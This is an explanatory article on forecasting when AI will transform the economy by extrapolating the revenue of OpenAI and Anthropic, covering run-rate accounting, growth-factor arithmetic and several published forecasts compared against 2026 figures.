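# Extrapolating AI company revenue to the date of transformative economic impact

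## Frontier AI revenue and the idea of transformative economic impact

Revenue extrapolation is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform the economy. A forecaster takes the revenue of the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, assumes it will keep growing at roughly its recent pace, and calculates the year in which it would reach a chosen size, such as a tenth of world output. The method attracts attention because this revenue has grown so quickly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have at least tripled their combined revenue every year since the start of 2024.

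You and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that if the leading AI companies' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will match the size of the current world economy in about six years. They call this arithmetic very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that within six years, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

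The choice is hard to dispute, because sales cannot grow faster than the whole economy for long. But "growth slows" covers very different outcomes. Growth could slow when annual sales reach $300 billion, a level that several technology companies already exceed, or $20 trillion, roughly the output of China.

### What the companies sell

Frontier AI companies develop and sell the most capable general models, and they earn most of their money from large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents and code, and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Some customers pay a fixed monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Others, mostly businesses, connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. They pay for both the tokens they send to the model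 and the tokens it produces.

Coding agents have become one of the most important products. A coding agent is a model that works on software by itself, reading the existing files, writing changes, running tests and trying again when they fail. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within a year of its general release. Agents raise revenue partly because an hour of their work uses far more tokens than a chat question does. OpenAI also has other sources of revenue, including advertising and cybersecurity products.

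In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes said businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and described that revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Conventional software companies sell licenses that renew each year, whereas a customer on metered access can halve its bill next month by halving its use. So far, almost all of the change in use has been upward. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the count a year earlier as 950.

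The filing also reports net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year before, of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. Increased spending by existing customers therefore seems to explain much of the growth, which makes total revenue sensitive to how much work a fairly small number of businesses give the models.

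### Run-rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is the amount a company books for a past quarter or year under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, usually about a month, scaled up to a year. The two are nearly equal when sales are steady, but when a company's revenue triples every year, a forecaster who confuses them can misjudge the starting point by a factor of two.

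Anthropic's results for 2025 show the size of the gap. Its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year, by You and Bye's figures, while the revenue it recognized came to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The two numbers are compatible. A run rate that climbs from 1 to 9 at a constant percentage rate has an average over the year of

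(9 − 1) / ln 9 ≈ 3.6,

so a company on that path books about $3.6 billion and still ends the year selling at a pace of $9 billion. Anthropic booked a billion dollars more than this, which fits a climb that was steeper early in the year. Epoch AI found weak evidence of the same thing when it fitted curves to the company's run rate: growth appeared to slow after July 2025, to about sevenfold a year.

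Forecasters mostly use run rates because they are more recent, but run rates are also somewhat unstable. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two results. One busy month therefore moves the whole annual figure. Reuters Breakingviews gave the same formula in May 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, so Anthropic probably calculated its spring and autumn figures the same way.

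That formula produced a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic cautions that the number comes from internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it is neither a forecast nor a substitute for recognized revenue. The company recognized $17.0 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Most of the difference is due to timing, since Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September and rose 14% in October.

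OpenAI's figures are harder to check because the company is private and its numbers become public mainly through leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays an anonymously sourced Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Forlini notes that a run rate may be scaled up from a quarter, a month or even a single day of revenue.

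A second leak gives a rough check on the first. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but revenue was growing fast during the quarter, so a run rate near $50 billion at the end of September is plausible.

### The revenue record

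Epoch AI compiles its revenue series from company disclosures and press reports, and converts each figure to an annual rate. The table gives Epoch's combined totals for the two companies, then the latest figure for each. The growth factor is the number by which revenue multiplies in a year. The August 2026 factor scales a 3.5-fold rise over less than eight months to a full year.

| Date | Company | Run-rate revenue | Annual growth factor since the previous row | Source |
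|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.1 billion | | You and Bye |
| Start of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.5 billion | 3.1 | You and Bye |
| Start of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion | 4.7 | You and Bye |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion | 7.5 | You and Bye |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | | EconoTimes |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | | Forlini |

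Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, but these two grew faster as they got larger through August 2026. You and Bye call the acceleration of 2026 "simply astonishing" and think it may reflect coding agents becoming good enough, around the end of 2025, for businesses to rely on them.

Growth has been slowing within 2026, though. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Adding the last two rows of the table gives $131 billion, about 25% more than in August. Growth at that pace, over roughly three months, would multiply the run rate by a little under two and a half in a year. The dates behind these figures are loose, and You and Bye warn against taking their own within-year calculations literally, but Anthropic's accounts also show growth slowing. Its recognized revenue rose 144% from the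 first quarter to the second, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then 47% to $17.0 billion in the third, though growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

The two companies' revenues have also diverged. OpenAI's $50 billion is about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal forecast. The Journal partly attributes this to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting change, especially since the strong third quarter followed a slower period, but they show that the combined trend now depends heavily on Anthropic.

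Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, Epoch AI extrapolated both companies' growth by fitting a constant rate to each one's record from the point where it first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. The fits gave annual growth factors of 3.4 for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic, and Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Both companies reportedly budgeted for slower growth in their internal plans for 2026, about 2.2 times for OpenAI and four times or less for Anthropic.

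Anthropic's run rate has since grown from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, and the company had disclosed a figure above $47 billion by late May. Tenfold annual growth would have taken it to about $61 billion, so it is about a third above its trend and far above its plan. OpenAI's run rate has grown from about $21 billion (the combined $30 billion less Anthropic's share) to about $50 billion in eleven months. That is roughly a fifth below the $64 billion or so its trend implied, and closer to its budget. The two deviations largely cancel in the combined total.

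### The common starting figure

Adding $81 billion and $50 billion gives a combined run rate of about $130 billion a year in late 2026, the starting point for all the worked examples below. Anthropic's figure is a month older than OpenAI's, and if Anthropic gained as much in November as it did in October, the total at the end of November was closer to $140 billion. The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic includes the full price, while OpenAI includes only its own share. Neither problem matters much when estimating a date several years away. If revenue triples every year, starting 10% higher means reaching any threshold only about one month sooner.

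The figure also leaves out Google and every other seller. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research outlet Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry's revenue, adjusted for double counting, was about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

### World output and transformative impact

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, or more than $200 trillion when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, $130 billion is about 0.1% of world GDP.

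That ratio gives a sense of scale, but it is not strictly a share of GDP, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses to avoid counting the same output twice. By Tully's account, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. Whatever part of that spending went to outside suppliers counts toward the suppliers' contribution to GDP. Similarly, when a bank pays for a coding agent, the fee is one of the bank's costs and enters GDP through the price of the bank's services.

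"Transformative AI" has no single definition, but most versions go back to Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he applied the term to AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Before the industrial revolution the world economy grew by a few tenths of a percent a year at most, and in recent decades it has grown by about 3%. Another jump of similar proportions would take growth to about 30% a year, and the world economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23. Tom Davidson used 30% as the benchmark in a 2021 Open Philanthropy report on whether AI could cause explosive growth.

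If AI raised world growth to 6% a year, that would be the largest economic event in living memory but would still fall far short of this standard. Some forecasters therefore use a lower threshold of a several-fold rise in growth.

Neither Karnofsky's definition nor Davidson's mark refers to the revenue of AI companies, and revenue is less closely related to them than the six-year calculation implies. If AI revenue tripled in one year from $4 trillion to $12 trillion, the extra $8 trillion would equal only about 7% of today's world output, even if all of it were output that the world would otherwise have lacked. But buyers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, in which case output would rise by more than revenue. You and Bye don't examine this relationship, and say only that a new industry with more than $10 trillion in annual sales would have a dramatic effect on the world. To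 forecast a date, a forecaster must choose a threshold level of revenue to treat as the sign that the transformation has come.

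## How a revenue trend is turned into a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold, the date follows from one line of arithmetic. Suppose revenue starts at R and multiplies by the same growth factor g every year. After one year it is R × g, after two years R × g², and after T years R × g^T. Setting the last expression equal to the threshold S and solving for T gives the constant-growth formula:

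T = ln(S / R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, but any other base gives the same answer. R and S have to describe the same kind of revenue from the same companies and countries. The growth factor comes from past revenue, and the formula assumes it will stay constant until revenue reaches the threshold.

The calculation uses logarithms because growth at a constant rate is repeated multiplication, and a logarithm counts multiplications. If revenue starts at $130 billion and triples every year, it reaches $390 billion after one year, $1.2 trillion after two, $3.5 trillion after three, $10.5 trillion after four and about $95 trillion after six. Revenue grows by about $1 trillion in the first two years and about $84 trillion in the last two, but it triples twice in each period.

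The table applies the formula to the common starting figure of $130 billion.

| Threshold | Multiple of $130 billion | Years at a growth factor of 2 | Years at 3 | Years at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| $10 trillion | 77 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| $20 trillion | 154 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| $120 trillion | 923 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

If revenue tripled every year from the end of November 2026, it would reach $600 billion in spring 2028, $10 trillion in late 2030, $20 trillion in mid-2031 and $120 trillion, about the size of the world economy, in early 2033.

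### How much each input matters

If revenue triples every year, a forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low gets a date that is too early by ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1 years. The error is the same whether the true threshold is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Two people who expect the transformation when AI revenue reaches $2 trillion and $20 trillion would therefore give dates only about two years apart. A twofold disagreement moves the date by less than eight months.

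Faster growth makes the threshold matter even less. The forecaster Thomas Larsen puts the threshold anywhere from $100 billion to $10 trillion in revenue at a single company, a hundredfold range, but his dates span only two years because he extrapolates Anthropic's tenfold annual growth.

Errors in current revenue have the same effect in the opposite direction, because the formula depends only on the ratio of S to R. If a forecaster used recognized revenue when the threshold was defined as a run rate, and the recognized figure was half the run rate, the forecast date would be about eight months too late.

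The growth factor works differently because it scales the entire waiting time. Revenue that quadruples each year reaches any threshold in half the time it would take if it doubled each year. The difference is about a year for a $600 billion threshold and five years for a $120 trillion one. A more distant threshold therefore makes the date depend more on the growth rate, and that rate has to stay constant for longer for the date to be right. If growth slows as revenue rises, each further tenfold increase takes longer than the one before, and the choice of threshold becomes important again.

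Two refinements each add a few months to the estimate. First, the world economy will grow while AI revenue catches up with it. If it grows 3% a year, AI revenue will take 6.4 years to match it instead of 6.2. Second, GDP covers a full year's output, whereas a run rate is based on roughly the latest month. When revenue is tripling annually, the total for the past twelve months is about 61% of the current run rate, so it reaches a given level five and a half months after the run rate does.

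### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked out a more detailed version in 2025. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, had given a median of about 20 years until AI could fully automate remote work, meaning paid work that people can do entirely through a computer. Greenblatt replied with an extrapolation of his own, which he described as not very careful:

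1. AI companies would take in about $20 billion in 2025, and their revenue had roughly tripled each year for two and a half years.
2. About half of that, $10 billion, would come from the United States. Greenblatt thought this might be somewhat low.
3. Each dollar of revenue would go with about $10 of extra GDP, because AI companies capture only part of the value of what they sell. This ratio is the value multiplier.
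4. The milestone was AI accounting for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion.
5. With a multiplier of 10, that required about $600 billion of revenue.
6. Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion at a factor of 3 takes ln(60) / ln(3) ≈ 3.7 years. Greenblatt rounded this to four and gave early to middle 2029.

The $600 billion in this calculation is US revenue. If Greenblatt had started from worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the wait would have been 3.1 years and the date would have fallen in 2028. If the United States still accounts for half of sales when it reaches that milestone, worldwide revenue will be about $1.2 trillion. Revenue that triples every year would take 2.0 years to grow from today's $130 billion to that level, compared with the 1.4 years in the table's first row.

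Greenblatt chose 20% of GDP because he wanted a point at which AI had made the economy substantially larger and had probably raised its growth rate. When revenue triples every year, two-thirds of the final level is added in the last twelve months. On his figures, that year adds $4 trillion, or 13% of US GDP, and he estimated the resulting economic growth at roughly 10%. That would be several times faster than US growth today but only a third of Davidson's 30% benchmark, the strictest definition of transformative AI.

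The multiplier is the least certain input. Greenblatt noted that some AI revenue displaces other revenue without adding much value, and that GDP may be a poor measure of value in any industry. He suggested that 3 or 5 might be more accurate than 10, and that this would delay the date by about a year. The formula gives a delay of 0.6 years for a multiplier of 5 and 1.1 years for 3.

He did not expect the trend to continue unchanged. Growth could slow if progress in AI capabilities stalled, investors stopped providing enough money, or chipmakers ran out of manufacturing capacity, which he expected around 2029 and possibly sooner. It could also slow because past growth might have come mostly from a few industries with limited demand. Growth could speed up if more useful models won customers at an increasing rate or AI systems sped up their own adoption, and the full automation of some kinds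 of work could bring one-time jumps in revenue. He suspected OpenAI's revenue had already been growing somewhat faster than exponentially, though he had no figures to confirm it.

The extrapolation depends most on Greenblatt's answer to the usual objection, that revenue follows an S-curve as a product reaches everyone who wants it. He accepted that this is the normal pattern but thought it applied less to AI, because most of the revenue growth came from the technology improving. If he is wrong, there is little reason to expect constant growth for four years, since most fast-growing companies slow down well before then. The 2026 acceleration gives his view some support because it came just after coding agents improved, but it is a single episode.

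He thought growth would probably slow. He gave about a 35% chance that, before 2030, revenue would keep growing at least exponentially until it passed $600 billion and AI would reach 20% of US GDP. He did not particularly like the method. He thought it makes very large changes within four years plausible but cannot rule out much later dates, because progress might slow. His similar estimate for the full automation of remote work gave about the same date.

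### Extrapolating to the size of the world economy

Some forecasters leave out the multiplier and extend the trend until AI revenue is about as large as the whole economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, includes a short calculation of this kind. It starts from frontier AI revenue of about $20 billion in December 2025, multiplies it by 4.1 each year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

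The group admits there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It takes the calculation seriously anyway because AI could in principle do every kind of work, so it has no obvious ceiling short of the whole economy. The group's stated milestone was AI revenue becoming the majority of world GDP. The $100 trillion used in the calculation is well above that, but using $50 trillion would have brought the date forward by only six months.

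Kokotajlo summarized the result as "Early 2030s" and called the method a decent proxy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. He gave the method some weight, but less than he gave the group's main model, which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The group preferred the main model because revenue trends change often and it wanted to forecast whatever drives them, and because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

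Kokotajlo's reading was therefore one piece of evidence in a broader forecast, which has since moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median date for the full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Code's revenue had grown rapidly. His group, the AI Futures Project, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research improve their successors very quickly. It could begin years before AI revenue rivaled world output, so an intelligence explosion in 2027 is consistent with revenue reaching that level in the early 2030s.

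You and Bye made their six-year calculation in August 2026, when combined revenue had reached about $105 billion. They treated tripling every year as roughly a tenfold increase every two years. Three tenfold increases, which take six years, would raise revenue from about $100 billion to about $100 trillion. The exact formula gives 6.4 years to reach $120 trillion.

They also estimated that, on the same trend, the leading AI companies would match the revenue of the largest technology companies within one to two years, and that in less than four years their annual revenue would equal the amount by which the world economy now grows each year. They called the six-year figure "not really a reasonable forecast" and meant it as a yardstick. If revenue triples again in the coming year, five of the six years will remain.

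You and Bye's use of the formula is weaker than Greenblatt's or Kokotajlo's because they attached no probability to the trend continuing. They proposed watching how long the tripling lasts, and they can quickly check the trend's near-term predictions.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The next table lists each calculation's assumptions. The last column keeps each forecaster's growth factor and threshold but starts from the late-2026 figure of $130 billion. For Greenblatt, it takes half of that figure to be from the United States.

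| Forecast | Starting revenue | Growth factor | Threshold | Original date | Date from late-2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | $10 billion (US) | 3 | $600 billion (US) | early to middle 2029 | late 2028 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | $20 billion | 4.1 | $100 trillion | end of 2031 | around August 2031 |
| You and Bye, August 2026 | $105 billion | 3 | about $120 trillion | about six years later | early 2033 |

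Greenblatt's assumptions implied that AI companies would take in about $60 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone recognized $33 billion in the first three quarters. The Information's figures for OpenAI imply a little under $7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If both companies hold their latest run rates through the fourth quarter, their combined 2026 revenue will be nearly $90 billion, roughly 45% above Greenblatt's figure. If revenue triples each year, that is about four months ahead of schedule.

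The December 2025 calculation was further off. Its trend line implied a run rate of about $73 billion by the end of November 2026, and the actual figure was about 80% higher. That gap moves the date by only five months. Most of it arose because the calculation started from combined revenue of $20 billion at the start of 2026, while You and Bye put the figure at $30 billion.

Kokotajlo had also said in advance that he would treat 2026 revenue growth of fourfold or more as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. By the end of November, revenue had already multiplied by about 4.4 since the start of the year, which met his threshold for earlier dates.

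Growth has slowed since August, and both companies are now below the annual tripling in You and Bye's calculation. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's was $40 billion in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's rose to $81 billion over the next three months, an annual growth factor of 2.4, and OpenAI's rose to $50 billion by the end of November, a factor of a little over 2. The period is short, but Ehsan notes that Anthropic warns in its own filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

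Forecasts for individual companies are a harder test. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue at least two months before the August 2026 date Epoch AI had projected, since Anthropic's run rate in late May already exceeded OpenAI's in August. This was still well within Epoch AI's 90% interval of February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI had cautioned that its intervals reflected only statistical noise in the data, not the chance that the trend itself would change.

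In the spring, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked for end-of-year revenue forecasts. The forecasters' reply was that extending the straight lines on graphs would put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion. But they found it hard to believe that Anthropic could get so far ahead with less computing power than OpenAI, because it would have to divert computing power from research and training or earn much higher margins. They therefore suspected that growth, or at least Anthropic's growth, might slow.

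So far, revenue has stayed closer to the straight line than that suspicion implied. Anthropic needs to grow about 11% a month in November and December to reach $100 billion, and it grew 14% in October. OpenAI is falling short, and would need to grow 20% in December, after two flat months, to reach its line. If Anthropic keeps up its October pace and OpenAI stays flat, their combined run rate will end the year at about $155 billion, close to the $160 billion the two lines predicted.

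None of these surprises about the level of revenue moved a date by more than about five months. Using 2026 data to revise the growth factor moves the date much more, and the result depends on which part of the year a forecaster uses. At the January to August pace of 7.5-fold a year, revenue would grow from $130 billion to the size of today's world economy by spring 2030. At the pace since August, about 2.4-fold a year, it would reach that size in the second half of 2034.

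## Which revenue figures to extrapolate

Forecasters can calculate the growth factor from several revenue series. They can use the revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI alone, the two combined, or the whole generative AI market. They can also use revenue from further up the supply chain, either that of the cloud providers that rent out computing power or that of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Extended at recent growth rates, these series reach $10 trillion at dates ranging from 2028 to 2038.

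### What each series counts

Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue, though Amazon keeps about $16 of it, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Anthropic also pays for computing power, which took 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If it rents all of that from Amazon, Amazon books another $48, and the two companies together report $164 of revenue from the bank's $100. Amazon spends part of its share on chips, which adds to a chipmaker's revenue too.

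A forecaster can extrapolate any one of these totals, but adding them together counts the same money several times. The threshold also has to match the series. If customers spend $10 trillion a year on AI, chip sales will be well below $10 trillion, because customers are paying for much more than chips.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic matches what their customers pay fairly closely, but it leaves out many other customers. Epoch AI described the gaps when it estimated model developers' revenue for 2023 and 2024, counting only what each developer earned by selling its own models to outside customers. That excluded Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models through its Copilot assistant and its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's AI sales were reportedly running at $13 billion a year in January 2025, twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic then. It also excluded whatever Google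 earns by adding AI answers to its search results, which Epoch AI thought might be much more than Google earned from selling access to its models. Epoch AI had to infer even Google's direct sales from web traffic and app use, and it allowed for an error of up to fivefold in either direction.

Exponential View's estimate for the whole generative AI market, about $175 billion a year in June 2026, fills many of these gaps. It also removes double counting, such as when a software company buys tokens from Anthropic and resells them inside its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had a run rate of $85 billion to $90 billion that month, about half the market. If the market tripled every year from June, it would reach $10 trillion in early 2030, about nine months before the two companies alone would.

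But a growth factor requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and this is a single estimate. The market as a whole has probably grown more slowly than the two companies. Given the size of Microsoft's AI sales, they are very unlikely to have had more than a third of the market at the start of 2025, and by June 2026 they had about half.

Cloud revenue has a longer record, but it mixes AI with ordinary data storage and web hosting. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% from a year earlier, to $46 billion, and Google's rose 103%. Ehsan notes that Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue came from Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and some of that money returns to them as cloud fees, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

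The table extends each series to $10 trillion. The combined series uses its average growth since the start of 2024, and the market estimate uses a growth factor of 3 taken from elsewhere.

| Series | Main problem | Latest annual rate | Growth factor | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | includes share gained from rivals | $81 billion | 10 | late 2028 |
| OpenAI | leaves out most sales by cloud partners | $50 billion | 3.4 | early 2031 |
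| OpenAI and Anthropic | leaves out Google and Microsoft | $130 billion | 4.1 | end of 2029 |
| Generative AI market | no growth record | $175 billion | 3 (assumed) | early 2030 |
| Amazon's cloud | mostly long-established services | $184 billion | 1.4 | 2038 |
| Nvidia, to January 2026 | measures a cost of supplying AI | $272 billion | 1.7 | 2032 |

### One company or both

The table takes its growth factors for Anthropic and OpenAI from Epoch AI's fitted curves. The 90% intervals are 8 to 12 for Anthropic and 3.3 to 3.6 for OpenAI. Both curves fit past revenue closely, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

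The intervals hardly affect the date. Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in 2.3 years at the bottom of its interval and 1.9 years at the top. Choosing OpenAI's growth rate instead of Anthropic's delays the date by about 1.8 years.

How closely a curve fits past revenue is also a poor guide to how well it will forecast. The data for Anthropic were seven times as probable under Epoch AI's alternative curve, in which growth slows to sevenfold a year after July 2025, as under a constant growth rate. Sevenfold growth would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to about $46 billion by the end of October. The actual figure was $81 billion, so the alternative curve gave a worse forecast than the constant rate.

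Anthropic's growth also combines market growth with gains in market share, which behave differently over time. A company's growth factor equals its market's growth factor multiplied by the factor by which its share changes. During 2025 Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold, as the two companies' combined run rate grew about 4.6-fold and Anthropic's share of it doubled from 15% to 30%. In the first ten months of 2026 Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold again, as the combined run rate grew about 4.4-fold and Anthropic's share doubled again to 62%.

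Anthropic's share of the market cannot double a third time. If it took every dollar that OpenAI now earns, its revenue would rise by a factor of 1.6, which is less than six months of growth in a market that triples every year. After that, Anthropic could grow only as fast as the market. Thomas Larsen's dates, which assume tenfold growth at Anthropic, therefore require the whole market to grow faster.

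Growth in the companies' combined revenue could speed up. OpenAI's run rate more than tripled in 2025 even as Anthropic gained on it, so Anthropic's revenue probably came in large part from new spending on coding agents rather than money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. If the two companies sold to separate groups of customers and each kept to its own trend, their combined revenue would grow 5.4-fold in 2026 and 7.1-fold in 2027, and the annual growth factor would keep rising toward 10 as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

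The second half of 2026 looks more like competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on customers disliking several of its new models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The positions reversed in the autumn. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, while OpenAI's was the same at the end of November as two months before (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Combined growth has fallen since August, whereas it would have risen if each company had followed its own separate trend. The combined series is therefore safer to extrapolate, because a customer who switches from one company to the other leaves it almost unchanged.

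### How much history to include

Even with the combined series, the date depends heavily on which months the forecaster uses. Each row below starts from $130 billion in late November 2026 and applies the growth factor from a different period.

| Period | Annual growth factor | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | 3.8 | autumn 2030 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 2.8 | autumn 2029 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5 | 2.2 | early 2029 |
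| Since August 2026 | 2.4 | 5.0 | late 2031 |
| Start of 2024 to November 2026 | 4.1 | 3.1 | end of 2029 |

The two periods within 2026 give dates almost three years apart. Both are less reliable than the other periods because converting a short period's growth to an annual rate magnifies any error in the revenue figures. For example, revenue rose about 25% in the roughly three months after August. If the latest total is 5% too low, the annual growth factor is close to 3 and the date is about eleven months earlier. A 5% error in the total for the end of 2025 would shift the date based on that year's growth by about one month.

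Errors in the dates of revenue figures also affect the forecast. In its estimates for 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the date of a reported revenue figure could be wrong by about two weeks. If the period since August was two and a half months, the growth factor was 2.9 and revenue would take 4.1 years to reach $10 trillion. If it was three and a half months, the factor was 2.1 and revenue would take 5.7 years.

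Growth rates measured over short periods are unstable, as Anthropic's 2026 figures show. Its run rate was $47 billion in May (Fortune 2026), $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. The annualized growth rate was about sevenfold from May to July, 1.7-fold from July to September and nearly fivefold in October. At those rates, the run rate would grow from $81 billion to $10 trillion in 2.5, 9 and 3 years, respectively.

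Some of this variation may be seasonal. Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, and Ehsan notes that the company warns in its filing that holidays can move its run rate. Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage is weak in the third quarter, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth. If the variation is seasonal, the slow growth in August and September and the rebound in October partly cancel out, and a figure from the end of December could also look low for seasonal reasons.

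Recognized revenue has the same problem. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) measured eight growth rates from Anthropic's filing and found that the slowest would put the next year's revenue at about $193 billion. Carrying forward the third quarter's slowdown instead gave about $82 billion. Anthropic's quarterly growth had dropped from 144% to 47%, roughly a third of its previous level, and repeating that drop every quarter reproduces the lower figure. On that path, revenue levels off at about $84 billion a year, far below $10 trillion. The path already looks too low, because it puts fourth-quarter revenue at an annual rate of about $78 billion, and Anthropic was above that rate in October.

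A window of at least a year avoids the seasonal problem and reduces the effect of small errors, but it responds slowly to real changes. You and Bye compare the acceleration of early 2026 to the launch of ChatGPT, which brought OpenAI more than tenfold growth in 2023 before growth fell to threefold in 2024. If coding agents produced a similar one-time jump, a twelve-month window will overstate growth until the months of the jump drop out of it.

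### How accounting definitions change the line

Anthropic's run rate is based mainly on the latest 28 days of usage, so it reflects the company's revenue about two weeks before the stated date. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four reflects its revenue about six weeks before the quarter ended. Choosing one measure over the other therefore shifts a forecast by only about a month, as long as the forecaster uses the same one throughout.

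A less obvious weakness of run rates is that companies choose when to announce them. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, used revenue for full calendar years because they expected companies to publicize revenue for some months and not others. This made little difference for OpenAI, where they found an annual growth factor of 3.2, compared with Epoch AI's 3.4. For Anthropic, they found conflicting reports, which gave growth factors from 2.6 to 11.5.

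At those two rates, revenue would grow from today's $81 billion to $10 trillion in 5.0 and 2.0 years respectively. Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing, which came out after the unofficial figures, gives recognized revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. That is an increase by a factor of 11.9, slightly above the top of the range, so the most optimistic unofficial figure was the most accurate.

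Price cuts can also hide growth in use. Anthropic's recognized revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, even though lower prices and discounts reduced it by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without that reduction, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Customers might have used less at the old prices, though, so the cuts probably lowered revenue growth by less than this.

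The largest accounting difference between the two companies is in how they count sales through cloud providers. Anthropic counts the full price, which is called gross booking, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which is called net booking. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

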